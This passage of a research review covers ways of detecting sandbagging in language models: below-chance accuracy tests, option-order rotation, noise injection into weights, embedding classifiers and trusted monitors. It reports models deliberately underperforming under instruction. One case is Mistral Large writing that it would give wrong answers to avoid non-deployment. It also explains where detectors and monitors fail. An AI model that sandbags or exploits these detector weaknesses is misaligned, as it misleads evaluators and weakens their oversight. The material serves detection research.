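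*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on three small models, with a study plan registered in advance. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, so chance was 10%. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects under four kinds of instruction, for 24,000 trials in total. One instruction told the model to underperform, as if it were a much weaker model. Another group of prompts asked it to answer as a struggling student, to disagree with the consensus or to pick the answer it thought least likely to be correct. The table averages accuracy over the four subjects.

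| Model | Ordinary instruction | Told to underperform | Told to disagree with the consensus | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45% | 43% | 38% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40% | 26% | 16% | 21% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42% | 39% | 34% | 5.0% |

Cacioli required accuracy to fall significantly below chance in at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject when the model was told to underperform. It did not do so in any of them. The lowest accuracy was 15.6%, for Llama on law questions.

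Cacioli corrected for testing 12 combinations at once, so a model had to score about 6% or less to count as significantly below chance. In physics and law, the models' ordinary accuracy was only 26–34%. If they guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, they would have scored 7–8% even by avoiding every answer they knew. The strict cut-off doesn't explain the negative result, though, because every score was above chance.

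The instruction to underperform had little effect on Qwen and Phi. They usually gave the same answers as before, and Qwen's accuracy was slightly higher on law and economics questions. Yet both fell well below chance when told to pick the least likely answer, with scores as low as 2.4% for Qwen in economics. Each score comes from only 167 questions, and four of the eight would pass the strict criterion on their own. The totals are clearer, with Qwen getting 38 of 668 questions right and Phi 33, compared with about 67 expected from guessing.

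These two models could therefore use their knowledge to give wrong answers, but the instruction to underperform did not make them do so. Cacioli suggests that "pick the least likely answer" describes a definite operation, while a model can follow "underperform" in many ways. Picking the least likely of ten options is also easier than specifically avoiding the right one, because a model that recognises an absurd option can pick it without knowing the right answer.

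Llama did change its answers when told to underperform. Depending on the subject, it gave wrong answers to 35–70% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. It did this mostly by favouring letters in the middle of the list, answering E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%, whereas its ordinary answers had been spread almost evenly over the ten letters. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points under the instruction to underperform.

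### Llama's preference for the letter E

The questions in that study kept their original option order, so Llama might have favoured the answers at E and F for their content. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli gave the same three models 2,000 questions with the options in their original order and again with the options rotated by one to nine places. The models answered both versions with and without an instruction to underperform.

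Rotation hardly changed Llama's choice of letters when it was underperforming.

| Letter | Share of answers, original order | Share of answers, rotated | Accuracy when the right answer is at this letter (rotated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 51.2% | 49.9% | 72.1% |
| F | 17.2% | 17.5% | 33.3% |
| G | 12.1% | 12.8% | 34.0% |

Llama's accuracy was 4.3% when the right answer was at A, but it chose E for 72.1% of the questions whose right answer was E. A model that avoided right answers would have avoided them at E as well. If right answers were evenly spread, Llama also chose E for about 47% of the other questions. Treating 72.1% as the hit rate and 47% as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.65. Llama was still more likely to choose E when E was right, so its answers retained some of the evidence despite a strong preference for certain letters.

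The preference was only a tendency. Cacioli had predicted that Llama would give the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions, but it did so on only 37.3%. It chose the same content on 19.7% and kept neither letter nor content on the other 43%, so the registered test was ambiguous. Two unrelated sets of answers with these letter frequencies would agree on about 31% of questions, so the letter chosen on any one question still depended a lot on the content. The evidence for a preference comes from the overall distribution of letters and the accuracy at each letter.

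Rotation can't separate letters from positions, so the two studies don't establish whether Llama favoured the letter E or the fifth place in the list. Either preference is response bias. Averaging over all ten rotations could cancel it and might recover more of the model's knowledge.

Cacioli proposes using how evenly a model spreads its answers across the letters as a sign of sandbagging. This is measured by entropy, scaled from 0 (always the same letter) to 1 (a perfectly even spread). Entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681 for Llama but stayed near 0.98 for Qwen and Phi, which again largely ignored the instruction. This test would need only the written answers. However, nobody has measured how often other unusual prompts would cause the same change, and an earlier finding about letters did not replicate. Phi favoured J in the first study but chose D most often in the follow-up.

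The conclusion is narrow because only one model clearly followed the instruction, and all three had fewer than 9 billion parameters and had to reply with a single letter without any reasoning. More capable models may follow such an instruction by working out the right answer and choosing another one. The below-chance test would then be more useful, and the uneven use of letters might disappear. Cacioli's study also tested only an explicit instruction, which may produce different behaviour from sandbagging that arises in training. As the follow-up notes, a model that successfully imitates a weaker one can defeat any test based on accuracy alone.

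### Adding noise to the weights

Another way to look for hidden ability is to damage the model slightly by changing its weights at random. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that such changes should rarely improve a model that is already performing as well as it can. If something is holding the model's score down, the changes may disrupt that mechanism before they destroy the ability.

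They added random numbers from a normal distribution to the weights and tested the model again, increasing the standard deviation of the noise in 100 small steps. They repeated this with five different sets of random numbers and calculated an improvement ratio:

φ = m/b

The ratio is m/b, where b is the score without noise and m is the best score with it. Models that had been prompted or trained to underperform had ratios of 1.18 to 10.3, and the others had ratios of 1.00 to 1.14. A simple classifier that used only the ratio classified 96% of cases correctly on models it had not been trained on. Ratios slightly above 1 are normal even without sandbagging, because m is the best of many scores and some will be high by luck.

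Noise can produce a high ratio without restoring an ability. Suppose a model avoids the right answers and scores 5% on a four-option test. Noise that only makes its answers random will raise the score to 25%, for a ratio of 5. The original score already shows that the model had some information about the answers, and the increase adds no further evidence of this. An evaluator should therefore check whether the score with noise is clearly above chance.

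This matters for the highest ratio, 10.3, which came from Phi-3-medium on grade-school science questions. Since no score can exceed 100%, the model's score without noise was at most about 10%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This result is also relevant to Cacioli's. Phi-3-medium is a larger relative of the small Phi model, and Tice and colleagues told the models to answer incorrectly, not just to underperform. The below-chance test can therefore detect prompted sandbagging in some models and under some instructions.

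Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are easier to interpret because the model has to produce a number and a random one is almost never right. In one experiment, researchers told Mistral Large to do its best but also let it read a developer's note warning that the developers would not deploy it if it did too well at mathematics. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems and often wrote in its reasoning that it would give a wrong answer to stay below the developers' limit. Two copies with added noise solved all 30, and their reasoning did not mention the note.

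Luck is an unlikely explanation. A model with an average two-thirds chance of solving each problem would solve all 30 at most about once in 190,000 attempts, so 500 noisy copies would probably not include even one perfect score, let alone two. The noise seems to have stopped the model from acting on the note while leaving its arithmetic intact.

This is the only case Tice and colleagues tested in which the model was not instructed or trained to do badly, so it's unclear how well the method would work on sandbagging that develops during training. The noise could also damage a difficult skill, such as writing large programs, before it disrupts whatever is hiding the skill. A score that does not rise is therefore weak evidence that a model is doing its best. The method also requires permission to change the weights, which outside testers of closed models may not have.

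Noise could also be used to test unlearning. Fan and colleagues' compression experiment, which likewise changed the weights slightly, restored some forgotten material in one unlearned model but not in another.

### Detectors that recognise the wrong thing

Some researchers instead train a classifier to separate honest answers from sandbagged ones using each answer's embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found that this appears to work well when the honest and sandbagged answers come from different models, with the classifier catching 89% of the sandbagged ones. It caught 2% when both came from the same model.

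The classifier had learned to tell the models apart, probably by their writing style. It could even separate one model's honest answers from another's. A high AUC shows only that a detector can separate the two sets of examples it received, which may differ in more than honesty. The same problem can affect a probe that compares an unlearned model with a never-learned one if their training differed in other ways.

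Lin and colleagues found a related fault in trusted monitoring, in which a model that the developers trust rates another model's outputs for suspicious behaviour. The ratings correlated at −0.66 with the correctness of the answers, so the monitor tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious. This seriously weakens a test for sandbagging, because an honest model that lacks the ability also gives wrong answers.

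Detectors can also fail to transfer from one kind of lie to another. Researchers at Anthropic got models to lie in 12 settings and trained the same models to answer whether they had lied. The training raised AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it included, but AUC was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. A larger model with no such training often did better than the trained detectors.

Asking a model directly whether it sandbags is also prone to bias. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging, and Llama-3.1-8B on 6 of 11. The 70B model agreed, for example, that its developers had trained it to underperform on certain tests. A general tendency to answer "yes" could produce such confessions, and an evaluator could check for it with reversed questions, as Dong and colleagues did for tool use.

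*Introspection Adapters* (2026) instead trains a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. The researchers tested it on two sandbagging models that the UK AI Security Institute had prepared for an earlier detection exercise, in which ten other methods had failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably. With the add-on, these two models reported some form of sandbagging more often than any of the comparison models that did not sandbag. But they did not describe their actual sandbagging behaviour, so the reports can justify further tests but cannot serve as a diagnosis.

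Another approach compares a model's answers to differently worded versions of the same question. *Same Question, Different Lies* proposes that a model without the ability will be consistently confused, while one that is faking will be less consistent because it has to choose how to appear weak each time. This assumption needs checking against a model that never acquired the ability, because its guesses may also change with the wording.

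Lin and colleagues report that a consistency check of this general kind caught 67% of sandbagging with a false-alarm rate of 5%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1. That is far better than the classifier's result on answers from a single model, but most flagged cases would still be false alarms if sandbagging were rare. If one case in 100 were sandbagging, only about 12% of flagged cases would be real.
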